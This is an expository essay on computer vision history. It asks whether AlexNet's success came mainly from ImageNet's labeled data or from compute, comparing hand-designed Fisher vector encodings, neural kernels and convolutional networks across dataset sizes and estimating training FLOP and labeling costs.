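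### Fixed features with modern hardware

If memory and compute held back hand-designed encodings in 2011, later hardware should have helped them catch up. The simplest test is to rerun the Fisher vector with far more of both. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) included such a rerun in a study of whether image classifiers do as well on new test photographs as on the old ones. The Fisher vector got 35.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet.

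Recht and colleagues' comparison greatly overstates AlexNet's lead over the Fisher vector. No public code existed for the best hand-designed systems of 2012, so they wrote their own, and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published result. The study is more useful for ruling out that the lead came from years of tuning networks on the same test images, which could have inflated their scores. On newly collected photographs, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the Fisher vector lost 11.0, so most of AlexNet's lead carried over.

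CIFAR-10 offers a fairer comparison, on smaller images. It has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. A linear classifier on 256,000 untrained random features reached 85.6% accuracy, and an early convolutional network built with Krizhevsky's software reached 88.5%. With this many images and such a simple task, fixed features came within three points of a learned network of roughly AlexNet's generation, though the best network in the study reached 98.4%.

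Kernel regression takes fixed features much further. It predicts the label of a new image by comparing it with every training image:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two images are, $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training images, $y$ holds the labels and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilizes the calculation. The result matches that of a linear classifier on a fixed, possibly infinite, list of features. The Fisher vector began as a kernel in which the similarity of two images is the inner product of their vectors. Modern neural kernels take their similarity measure from an untrained, infinitely wide neural network. They have the structure of a convolutional network, but labels never change their features.

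In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran kernel regression on up to five million images, about a hundred times as many as earlier work with such kernels. They used CIFAR-5m, which consists of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. At the largest size, the table of similarities took up 100 terabytes. Computing time also depends on the kernel. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a simple kernel takes less than a minute on one graphics chip and has an error of around 40%, while their best convolutional kernel takes around 300 hours and has an error of about 10%.

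Beyond about a hundred labeled images, every kernel's error fell steadily as the training set grew by four to five orders of magnitude, so models with fixed features can keep improving with millions of images. The richer kernels had lower error, and their error also fell faster as images were added.

Kernels match networks in some comparisons but not others. On CIFAR-10, with 20 altered copies of each photograph, the best kernel reached 91.2%, while a network with the corresponding architecture reached 96.0%, less than half the error. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 100,000 images in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7%, and two networks trained without altered copies reached 43.1% and 45.4%. Altered copies add little compute for a network, which processes one image at a time, but a kernel compares pairs of images, so 20 copies of each image mean 400 times as many comparisons. *Finite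 Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020) had already found on a smaller scale that kernels beat ordinary fully connected networks but lose to convolutional ones.

Adlam and colleagues could not use full ImageNet, though its 1.2 million images are fewer than they had already handled. The computation needed to compare two images grows with the square of the number of pixels. ImageNet photographs at the usual resolution have 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, so each comparison would take about 2,400 times as much computation. Even on 2023 hardware, then, compute limited what fixed features of this kind could do with ImageNet.

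### Whether learned features make the curve steeper

Fixed features can fall behind through either constant in the previous section's data term, $B/n^{b}$. They might have a larger $B$, which raises the whole curve, or a smaller exponent $b$, which makes it less steep. If two methods differ only in $B$, the better one has the same proportional lead with a thousand images as with a million, so ImageNet's size gives it no extra advantage. If the exponents differ, the method with the larger exponent gains on the other with every added image, so it can do worse on small datasets and still do better on large ones.

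Hestness and colleagues found that, among neural networks, changes in design affect only $B$. They trained models on successive subsets of data, each roughly double the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each. In language modeling, two quite different kinds of network had exponents within 1% of each other. Doubling the layers in one made it slightly less accurate but did not change the exponent. Two speech recognition systems with different designs shared an exponent of 0.299. If this rule held for every kind of model, the Fisher vector would have had the same exponent as AlexNet, and researchers could have seen the network's lead on much smaller datasets.

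But their experiments didn't test that, because all the systems they compared learned their own features. For images, they tested only ResNets, on subsets of ImageNet with between 1 and 800 images per class. Doubling the images cut top-1 error by about 19% (an exponent of 0.309) and top-5 error by about 29% (an exponent of 0.488). The best ResNet also grew by about half with each doubling of the dataset. Networks, like the Fisher vector, have to get larger to use more images.

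The closest comparison of fixed and learned features comes from Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. For small changes in its weights, a network behaves like

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

where $w_0$ are its random starting weights. The gradient on the right can serve as a fixed list of features for a linear model, much as the Fisher vector uses the gradient of a Gaussian mixture. Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network and two fixed versions of it, one of normal width and one infinitely wide, in the same way. What differs is whether training can change the features.

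On the task of telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, the exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinitely wide fixed version and 0.185 for the other fixed version. The network needs about 10 times as many images to halve its error, and the better fixed version needs about 26 times as many. The network stayed ahead across changes to its width, learning rate and training details, with exponents between 0.262 and 0.333.

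They also trained a network on a limited number of images and then froze its features, which gave a less steep curve than letting the network keep learning. Training on more images before freezing, up to about a million, kept improving the features, as measured by how well a simple model using them could learn from 500 images. Labels were still improving the learned features at that scale, while in a hand-designed encoding they could only adjust the final weights.

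The effect of this difference in exponents grows with the number of training images. Caltech-101 had about 3,000, and the ImageNet contest had more than 400 times as many. With exponents of 0.307 and 0.213, that increase would multiply the ratio between the two errors by about 1.8. This calculation is only an illustration, because exponents from a two-class task with tiny synthetic pictures may not hold for ImageNet. Vyas and colleagues claim only that such cases exist, and note that a kernel other than the network's own might do better.

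The two findings are compatible if most changes within the family of neural networks shift the curve, while the change from fixed to learned features makes it steeper. But in experiments by Adlam and colleagues, a better design steepened the curve even though the features were fixed, so a Fisher vector might have a different exponent from a neural kernel. Training Fisher vectors and a convolutional network on the same growing subsets of ImageNet would settle the matter, but none of these experiments did that.

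### Adding learned layers to the Fisher vector

Adding some learning to the Fisher vector while keeping the data the same is another way to find out what it lacked. *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) inserted a single learned layer. The system first computes Fisher vectors for thousands of small overlapping windows instead of for the whole image. It then uses classifiers trained on the image labels to predict the 1,000 classes, which shorten each vector to 1,000 numbers. Finally, it joins neighboring windows in blocks of four and summarizes the blocks across the whole image with a second Fisher vector.

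The table gives accuracy on the 2010 contest data, with the same 1.2 million training images for each system.

| System | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fisher vector | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Second Fisher vector alone | 56.2% | 77.7% |
| Both together | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| AlexNet's design, one view per test image | 61% | 81.7% |

The combined system closed almost three-quarters of the gap in top-1 accuracy and about half of the gap in top-5. It didn't use the random crops and dropout that AlexNet relied on, and the version without color trained in about a day on 200 processor cores, with no graphics chips. Not all of the gain came from learning, since the second vector on its own was barely better than the first, and using both made the encoding more than twice as long.

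The two approaches also captured different information. When Simonyan and colleagues combined the predictions of their system, which used hand-designed features, with those of a convolutional network, top-1 accuracy rose to 66.8%, from 62.9% for the network alone. A gain this large suggests that the network hadn't extracted everything useful from the labels, although averaging any two good systems usually helps a little.

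In *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks*, Perronnin and Larlus (2015) kept the Fisher vector encoding unchanged but replaced the linear classifier with several fully connected layers trained by backpropagation. This clearly beat standard Fisher vector systems without the heavy computation of a convolutional network. The older systems were therefore limited partly by their classifiers.

Other hybrids used labels to train more of the pipeline. The method in *Deep Fisher Kernels* learns the Gaussian mixture together with the classifier, instead of fitting it beforehand without labels. *Deep FisherNet for Object Classification* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) also replaced SIFT with a convolutional network that describes the patches. A Fisher layer then summarizes them, and backpropagation trains the whole system. On PASCAL VOC it was more accurate than both a plain convolutional network and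 a standard Fisher vector. The Fisher vector's way of summarizing patches was therefore still useful four years after AlexNet, when the patch descriptions were also learned from labels.

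## How convolutional networks perform with few labeled images

If AlexNet needed ImageNet, similar networks should perform badly without it. Several groups trained convolutional networks on small datasets, some before 2012 and some soon after. On the photo collections of the 2000s, networks trained from scratch (starting from random weights and using no other images) performed much worse than hand-designed encodings. But on digits and traffic signs, convolutional networks already gave the best results with a few tens of thousands of images, so the number of labels a network needs depends heavily on the task.

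### One network, with and without ImageNet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, which took 12 days on one graphics chip. They then tested the design on Caltech-101 and on Caltech-256, a later collection with about 30,000 photographs in 256 categories. They trained one version from scratch on the Caltech photographs. In the other, they kept the first seven layers' ImageNet weights and trained only the final classifier on Caltech. Some photographs appear in both ImageNet and the Caltech collections, so they removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network.

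The table gives top-1 accuracy on Caltech-256 for different numbers of training images per class. The Fisher vector results come from Sánchez and colleagues and are for the version that uses color as well as edges, because the network also receives color.

| Method | 15 images | 30 images | 45 images | 60 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network from scratch | 9.0% | 22.5% | 31.2% | 38.8% |
| Fisher vector | 41.0% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
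| Network pretrained on ImageNet | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.7% | 74.2% |

The Fisher vector reached 54.8% accuracy with 60 images per class, even without color. On Caltech-101, with 30 images per class, the network trained from scratch scored 46.5%, the best earlier system scored 84.3%, and the pretrained network scored 86.5%.

The same lab had trained the same design on hundreds of times as many images, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the poor results of training from scratch. Zeiler and Fergus took their Caltech-101 result to show "the impossibility of training a large convnet on such a small dataset". After ImageNet pretraining, the network beat the best earlier result on Caltech-256 with six images per class, while the earlier result had used 60 per class.

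People who built convolutional networks already knew that they performed poorly with few labeled images. In his lecture slides *Deep Learning* (2008), LeCun reported that a network trained only on labeled images got 20% accuracy on Caltech-101 with 30 images per class. A slide in his *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2009) had the heading "supervised ConvNets don't work with few labeled samples". His group hoped to learn the features from unlabeled images instead, and Ranzato, Huang and colleagues had reached 54% that way in 2007.

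The rise from 20% in 2008 to 46.5% in 2013, with the same number of labels, suggests that better methods helped even on small datasets, but the 2013 network was still almost 38 percentage points behind the best earlier system. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016, written in 2011), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues argued that with the right non-linear functions between layers, first learning from unlabeled images adds little.

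The network trained from scratch fell short mainly in its later layers. Zeiler and Fergus trained a linear classifier on the features from each layer of the pretrained network in turn. On Caltech-101, it scored 44.8% using the first layer, 72.3% using the third and 86.2% using the fifth. All eight layers trained from scratch did barely better than the linear classifier on the first pretrained layer, which contains mostly edge and color detectors that convolutional networks learn from almost any collection of photographs.

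The pretrained network didn't get the best result on every dataset. On PASCAL VOC 2012, it averaged 79.0%, and the best competition entry averaged 82.2%. VOC photographs often show whole scenes with several objects, but the network's final classifier could predict only one object per image.

### Why a network needs more labels

AlexNet has 60 million weights, and Caltech-101's labels provide very little information to set them. Thirty images in each of 101 classes make about 3,000 labels. Each label carries at most 6.7 bits, so the total is at most about 20,000 bits. ImageNet's labels carry about 600 times as much.

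The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Fisher vector's linear classifier also has far more weights than training images. With 131,072 numbers per image and 256 classes, it has about 34 million weights, and it learns them from 15,360 Caltech photographs without overfitting badly. Its encoding is fixed, which limits what training can do. If training penalizes large weights, the best weights for a class always have the form

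$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \phi(x_i)$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the encoding of training image $i$. However long the encoding is, training only has to choose $n$ numbers per class, one for each training image, and the penalty keeps these small. The encoding also builds in knowledge about images. For example, it describes patches by the directions of their edges, so a change in brightness has little effect.

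A convolutional network has to learn the features $\phi$ from the labels, so coincidences in the training photographs, such as a background that happens to recur in one class, can shape those features too.

Convolutional networks can overfit large datasets too. Zeiler and Fergus enlarged the middle layers of their ImageNet network, which was trained on 1.3 million images, and then also doubled the size of its two large fully connected layers. The doubling cut top-1 error on the training images from 18.8% to 10.0% but raised it on new images from 37.5% to 38.3%, so there were too few training images for the extra weights to help.

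Experiments with random features show how little a network learns from a small dataset. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that small networks with random, untrained filters did almost as well on Caltech-101 as networks with learned ones. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tried random filters in a network like AlexNet on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly when one or two layers were random, and was close to chance with three. They suggest that the trained networks in the 2009 experiments may have been overfitting, which would have made random filters look good by comparison. The two experiments also used different designs, and Yosinski and colleagues note that random filters might do much better on ImageNet with other settings.

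Starting from good pretrained weights matters more than having few weights to train. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) pretrained a network on ImageNet, then trained all its layers further on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has only 5,011 training images. They used low learning rates in the pretrained layers to limit overfitting. Average precision rose from 79.7% to 82.4%, even though the network had tens of millions of weights to adjust. The best Fisher vector scored 68.0%. They didn't train a network from scratch on VOC, so these results show the value of pretraining but not how well a network could perform with the VOC labels alone.

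Pretraining also makes the final classification step much easier. Chatfield and colleagues trained a version of their network that describes each image with 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It still scored 78.6% on VOC, over ten points higher than a Fisher vector of 84,000 numbers.

### Augmentation and dropout as substitutes for data

Augmentation trains a network on altered copies of labeled images, such as the crops and mirror images used for AlexNet. It can teach the network to recognize a cat that is slightly further left in the frame without more labeling. But it can only teach the kinds of variation that researchers know how to produce, and cropping a photograph of one chair can't show what a different chair looks like.

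The Fisher vector systems that AlexNet beat didn't use augmentation. Sánchez and colleagues pointed this out when they compared their best top-5 accuracy on the 2010 contest data, 74.5%, with AlexNet's 83.0%. Chatfield and colleagues later gave both methods the same ten crops and mirror images on VOC. Average precision rose from 64.4% to 67.2% for a Fisher vector and from 77.0% to 79.9% for a pretrained network. Augmentation gave AlexNet some advantage in the earlier comparison, but the gain is probably too small to explain the whole gap. The two tests use different measures, so their percentage-point differences aren't directly comparable.

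Of the network's 2.9-point gain on VOC, 0.8 points came from training on the extra copies and 2.1 came from averaging the network's descriptions of ten crops of each *test* image. Mirror images alone made almost no difference, and taking more crops didn't help. Pretraining had already included crops and mirror images, so augmentation might help more when a network is trained from scratch.

Dropout switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. A layer of 4,096 units has $2^{4096}$ possible patterns of active units, so the network almost never processes a photograph twice with the same units active. This makes the photograph harder to memorize through one particular combination of units, even though dropout adds no new images. During testing, all units are active and their outputs are halved to compensate.

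Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in 2012 that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed. Much like the crops, it uses more compute to make up for having fewer labels. These techniques can only partly make up for the lack of labels in small datasets. Zeiler and Fergus used crops, mirror images and dropout in their standard training procedure, so the poor results they got when training from scratch probably already include the benefit.

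### Where the learning curves cross

The table gives top-1 accuracy for both methods with few and with many labels. Its results for the 2010 ImageNet contest are those of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman from the previous section.

| Method | Few labels: Caltech-256, 60 per class | Many labels: ImageNet 2010, about 1,260 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | 57.3% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional network from scratch | 38.8% | 61% |

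The Fisher vector leads the network by 18.5 points with 15,360 labeled images but trails it by 5.6 points with 1.26 million. A researcher who tested both methods on Caltech-256 in 2010 would have had good reason to choose the Fisher vector. Zeiler and Fergus questioned the usefulness of benchmarks with fewer than 10,000 training images.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The two datasets differ in classes and photographs as well as size, so accuracies can't be compared across columns. Zeiler and Fergus used a network designed for ImageNet, and a smaller one might have overfitted less on Caltech and narrowed the Fisher vector's lead. The hand-designed systems also benefited from outside data, because researchers had chosen their settings through experiments on other image collections.

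On Caltech-256, going from 30 to 60 images per class reduced the Fisher vector's lead over the network from 26.9 points to 18.5. If every further doubling reduced it by the same 8.4 points, the network would catch up at about 280 images per class, or some 70,000 in total. This is a rough extrapolation, and the network might catch up sooner because the lead was shrinking faster with each doubling.

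ImageNet itself gives another estimate. Yosinski and colleagues trained AlexNet's design from scratch on all 1,000 classes, but limited the number of images per class:

| Maximum images per class | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,300 (full dataset) | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% |
| 750 | 51.5% |
| 500 | 47.6% |
| 250 | 38.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% (chance) |

Every run had the same number of training steps and took about four days on one chip, so compute stayed fixed while the amount of data changed. With 250 images per class, the network trained on each image about 205 times, compared with 40 times on the full dataset, but the extra repetition didn't make up for having fewer images.

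At 250 images per class, the network had lost 16.7 points. It led the Fisher vector by 5.6 points on the 2010 data. If that lead carries over to this experiment, the Fisher vector would be ahead at 250 images unless it lost more than 11 points, or almost five per halving of the dataset. The Fisher vector lost about eight points on Caltech-256 when the images were halved from 60 to 30 per class, but it would probably lose less per halving on a larger dataset. A crossing point of a few hundred images per class is therefore plausible on ImageNet too.

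The network needs less data than its collapse at 100 images suggests. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor convergence, meaning that training barely improved the network, and other settings might have fixed this. Zeiler and Fergus's network learned something from only 15 images per class on Caltech-256.

The last step in the table adds only about 30% more images, so its gain of 1.1 points corresponds to about 3 points per doubling. That is less than the 6.5 points gained from 500 to 1,000 images, but still considerable. Yosinski and colleagues, however, thought that their curve was almost flat at the top and that much more data wouldn't help AlexNet significantly.

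Their main experiment also suggests that labeled images of other classes helped a network even when it had almost 1,300 labeled images for each of its own. They split the 1,000 classes at random into two halves of about 645,000 images each, trained a network on one half, and copied some of its layers into a new network, which they then trained on the other half. With all layers still learning, the new network did 1.6 points better on average than one trained from scratch, and 2.1 points better when they copied at least five layers. Longer training doesn't explain this, because networks that started with layers from the *same* half and trained for just as long gained very little.

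### Digits, toys and traffic signs

Dan Cireşan, who built DanNet, won several contests in 2011 and 2012 with networks trained on only tens of thousands of labeled digits or traffic signs. Zeiler and Fergus also credit him and his colleagues with the best results at the time on CIFAR-10 and on NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

The datasets were small in total, but they had many images per class because they had few classes. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images in ten classes. That is 6,000 per class, almost five times as many per class as ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class. The traffic sign contest had 43 kinds of sign, with several hundred images of each on average. All three exceed the few hundred images per class at which the curves seem to cross on photographs, while Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 are well below that number.

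The images were also simpler. A digit fills a small, plain picture, and every stop sign in a country has the same design. Most of the variation comes from position, angle, stretching and lighting, which augmentation can imitate well. According to LeCun's 2008 slides, adding distorted copies of the digits cut the best MNIST error rate for convolutional networks from 0.62% to 0.40%, and for support vector machines, a standard classifier that doesn't learn its own features, from 1.40% to 0.67%. By 2012 the record was below 0.3%, close to human performance.

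Results in the same slides suggest that the network's advantage grew on harder tasks. On a small version of NORB, a convolutional network had an error rate of 6.0% and a support vector machine 11.6%. On a larger version, the error rates were 7.8% and 43.3%. However, the support vector machine was a weaker method than the Fisher vector, so these results may overstate networks' lead over the best hand-designed methods.

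Cireşan's results therefore suggest that by 2011 the method and the chips were good enough to win wherever a task had enough labels for its difficulty. For everyday photographs in hundreds of classes, a few hundred images per class adds up to roughly 50,000 to several hundred thousand labels. Caltech-256 and PASCAL VOC had too few, and ImageNet had enough. On this evidence, a network might have won with a dataset much smaller than ImageNet, though by a smaller margin.

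### Training from scratch with later methods

Better networks and faster chips have reduced the number of labels a network needs. AlexNet's design failed with 100 ImageNet images per class in Yosinski's experiment, while Hestness and colleagues' ResNets began to beat guessing at about 25 per class. Poor settings may explain part of the difference. In Recht's comparison on CIFAR-10, later networks also increased their lead over random features without extra labels.

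These results probably lower the crossing point from a few hundred images per class, but probably not below 25 for photographs like ImageNet's. Fisher vectors already classify far better than chance with that little data. On SUN 397, which has 397 scene categories, Sánchez and colleagues reached 37.4% accuracy with 20 images per class, while guessing would give 0.25%.

Training from scratch still isn't the usual approach when labels are scarce. In the 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, training a good network takes hundreds of labeled examples even for a toy task. To tell cats from trucks with 15 training images of each, the book reuses a network trained on 600 pictures of airplanes and cars. This pretraining lets a network work with very few labels for the new task, but only because it has already learned from other images.

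## How much compute was needed once ImageNet existed

From 2010, anyone who entered the ImageNet contest could download about 1.2 million labeled images for free. The remaining step was to train a large model on them. AlexNet's training run took about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP), which two gaming graphics cards completed in under a week. A student could afford those cards in 2011, but the same money would have bought far less computing power a decade earlier.

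### Counting AlexNet's operations

Nearly all the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP. In AlexNet's first layer, every output comes from an 11 by 11 patch of pixels in three colors, so it takes 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 multiply-adds. The layer has 290,400 outputs, which makes 105.4 million multiply-adds per image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the layer sizes used to calculate the other rows in the same way.

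| Layer | Outputs | Multiply-adds per output | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 223.9 |
| Convolutional 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 149.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112.1 |
| Convolutional 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 74.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 |

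The convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with 4% of the weights, because they reuse each weight at many positions in the image.

Classifying one image therefore takes about 724 million multiply-adds, and training on it takes three times as many. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the factor of three. For each layer, backpropagation has to work out how the error changes with the layer's weights and also how it changes with the layer's inputs. Each calculation costs about as much as the original pass. Krizhevsky's team made roughly 90 passes over 1.2 million images, so the total is

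$$0.724 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 3 \times 90 \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the same figure and checks it against the running time. Each of the two Nvidia GTX 580 cards could perform at most 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. Running for five and a half days at a third of that speed, the two cards together would perform $5.0 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The one-third is an assumption, so the close match is only weak support for the figure. In Epoch AI's own tests, convolutional networks on single cards ran at 30 to 75% of the maximum speed, which would put AlexNet's total between $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

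The figure covers one network, which had an error of 18.2%. Training the five networks that were averaged took five times as much compute. Hsu says that Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. At five and a half days per run, one machine can complete about 66 full runs in a year, which would total $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so the whole project may have used dozens of times as much compute as the final run.

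On the other hand, a smaller network trained on half the hardware would probably also have won. Krizhevsky's team trained a version with half as many filters in most layers on a single card. Its top-5 error was only 1.2 points higher than that of the full network, which had beaten the runner-up by eight points. The smaller network took slightly longer to train than the full network did on two cards.

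### The same run on older hardware

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. By that rule, the price of Krizhevsky's cards would have bought 5.7 times less computing power in 2007 and 32 times less in 2002. On hardware of that price, his training run would have taken about a month in 2007 and six months in 2002.

But researchers couldn't easily use graphics cards for this work until Nvidia released CUDA, its programming system for them, in 2007. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that moving deep learning from ordinary processors to graphics cards at first made it 5 to 15 times faster, and by 2012 more than 35 times faster. The table uses the factor of 35 and assumes one ordinary processor in place of each card.

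| Year | Two graphics cards | Two ordinary processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.5 days | 6 months |
| 2007 | 1 month | 3 years |
| 2002 | 6 months (if anyone could have programmed them) | 17 years |

These are rough estimates. If graphics cards in 2007 gave only the early speed-up of 5 to 15 times, the run would have taken two to seven months. Memory would also have been a problem, because the 2012 network didn't fit on one card even with 3 gigabytes.

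Krizhevsky needed many training runs. At 2007 speeds, each would have taken about a month, and 66 would have taken between five and six years. A big laboratory could have used more machines. In principle, 200 processors from 2002 could have finished a single run in about two months if someone had found a way to split the training among them without much waste. OpenAI notes that limits on such splitting long restricted how much compute a single model could use.

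All of these estimates assume that ImageNet already existed, and its million images made compute scarce. Training time grows in proportion to the number of images, so 90 passes over the 3,000 or so training images of Caltech-101 would have taken about 20 minutes on Krizhevsky's cards and around 16 days on two processors from 2002. A lack of compute therefore didn't keep large networks from doing well on the photo collections of the 2000s. They could have been trained, but judging by the evidence in the previous section, they would have done worse than hand-designed encodings.

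Thompson and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the compute needed for training grows at least with the square of the number of images. Deep networks work best with more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow with the number of images. Training compute depends on the product of the two. By this argument, ten times as many images call for at least a hundred times as much compute.

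### What the rival systems used

The researchers who lost in 2012 also had access to a lot of computing power. The table compares hardware time and accuracy on the 2010 contest data. The first row is for Sánchez and Perronnin's 2011 system, and the next two are for the network of stacked Fisher vectors that Simonyan and colleagues built in 2013.

| System | Hardware time | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
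| Fisher vector, edges and color | 112 processor-days | 74.3% |
| Deep Fisher network, edges only | 200 core-days | 73.7% |
| Deep Fisher network, edges and color | about 400 core-days, if color takes as long as edges | 79.2% |
| AlexNet, one view per test image | 11 card-days, or about 385 processor-days | 81.7% |

The conversion for AlexNet again uses the factor of 35, and the result could be several times too low. If the processor in that comparison had four cores, AlexNet's run would correspond to about 1,500 core-days. Simonyan and colleagues say their own system takes less computation to train than a convolutional network. Still, a group with a 200-core cluster could have matched the total arithmetic of AlexNet's run in about a week.

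A lack of machines doesn't explain why the hand-designed systems lost. The two approaches differed more in how well they could use extra arithmetic. Graphics cards multiply and add very quickly but have little memory, which suited a network with 60 million weights that processed 128 images at a time. For the largest Fisher vectors, the slow part was moving terabytes of encodings, which a faster chip doesn't speed up much.

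### The price of labels and the price of compute

The two cards were consumer products that sold for a few hundred dollars each. The labels cost much more, though any estimate of the difference involves some guesswork.

At the speed the ImageNet team assumed in an early estimate for student labelers, checking the roughly 12.8 million candidates behind the 1.28 million contest images would have taken about 5,300 hours. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, that comes to about $53,000, perhaps 50 times the price of the cards. The real project paid workers by the task and had them vote more often on difficult concepts, so the true cost could be much higher or lower. The estimate would have to be more than ten times too high to change the conclusion.

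The lead times differed even more. Li's team needed two or three years to build ImageNet, whereas anyone could buy a GTX 580 the day it went on sale in late 2010. Krizhevsky still needed time to put the card to use. According to Hsu, he had already written convolutional network software for the small CIFAR-10 images, and he extended it to several cards before starting his year of retraining.

This comparison favors compute partly because video game players had already funded decades of work on graphics chips, whereas labeled photographs had no mass market. The ImageNet team paid for the labels once, and every research group could then use them. Each group had to buy its own graphics cards and run them again for each experiment. The Toronto team therefore got its labels for free and had to ration compute, even though labels were the more expensive input for the field as a whole.

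That may be why "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the winners' 2012 paper, predicts in its introduction that the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

Alexander Wissner-Gross generalized from lead times like these to argue that datasets hold back AI more than algorithms do. In his essay for Edge, advances came on average about 18 years after the key algorithm and less than 3 years after the key dataset.

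AlexNet fits the pattern of breakthroughs following datasets more closely than algorithms. It came 22 years after LeCun and his colleagues published a convolutional network trained by backpropagation in 1990, but only three years after ImageNet. However, it came less than two years after the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train it. If ImageNet deserves more credit than the algorithm because it was more recent, then the graphics card deserves more credit than ImageNet.

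The date of the key algorithm also depends on which algorithm counts as key. AlexNet relied on the activation function $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which Nair and Hinton had recommended in 2010, and on dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012. The wait between the key algorithm and AlexNet would shrink from 22 years to two with the activation function, or to none with dropout.

A bigger problem is that the gap between dataset and advance is short almost by definition. People called AlexNet a breakthrough because of its score on ImageNet, which it could not have achieved before ImageNet existed. Researchers also tend to build a dataset when a problem starts to look solvable, so a short gap may reflect their good judgment about timing.

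Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* extends the argument to language models and attributes each of their four big breakthroughs to a new source of data. Timing is even weaker evidence there. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2017. When compute grows that fast, every advance comes shortly after a new level of compute as well as a new dataset.

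### Five years on the same images

A better test is to keep the images fixed and see whether results stop improving. The ImageNet contest did this for years, and the winning top-5 error still fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attributed the progress up to 2015 to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances", and did not list more data.

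Contest entries usually average the predictions of several networks, which makes them hard to compare. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained single networks of many designs with similar settings, each for 90 passes over the same 1.28 million images. They scored only one crop of each test image, which is the main reason their accuracies are a few points below the published ones.

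| Network | Training compute (AlexNet = 1) | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 79.0% |
| VGG-11 | 10.4 | 86.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 2.6 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 92.8% |

More compute helped, but how a network used it also mattered a great deal. VGG-11, essentially a deeper AlexNet, used twice as much compute as ResNet-50 and made nearly twice as many errors. Across published ImageNet models, Thompson and colleagues found that halving the error was associated with roughly 500 times as much computation per pass. ResNet-50 cut AlexNet's error by two-thirds with five times the compute, so most of that gain must have come from its design.

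Hernandez and Brown mainly measured how much compute each design needed to match AlexNet. They recorded the first pass through the training data at which a network reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, then multiplied the number of passes by the operations per pass. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 4 passes instead of 90 and used half as many operations per image. ShuffleNet, from 2018, needed 25 times less. It took 20 passes but used 5.5 times fewer operations per image than AlexNet. On average, the compute required halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made training AlexNet only 11 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019.

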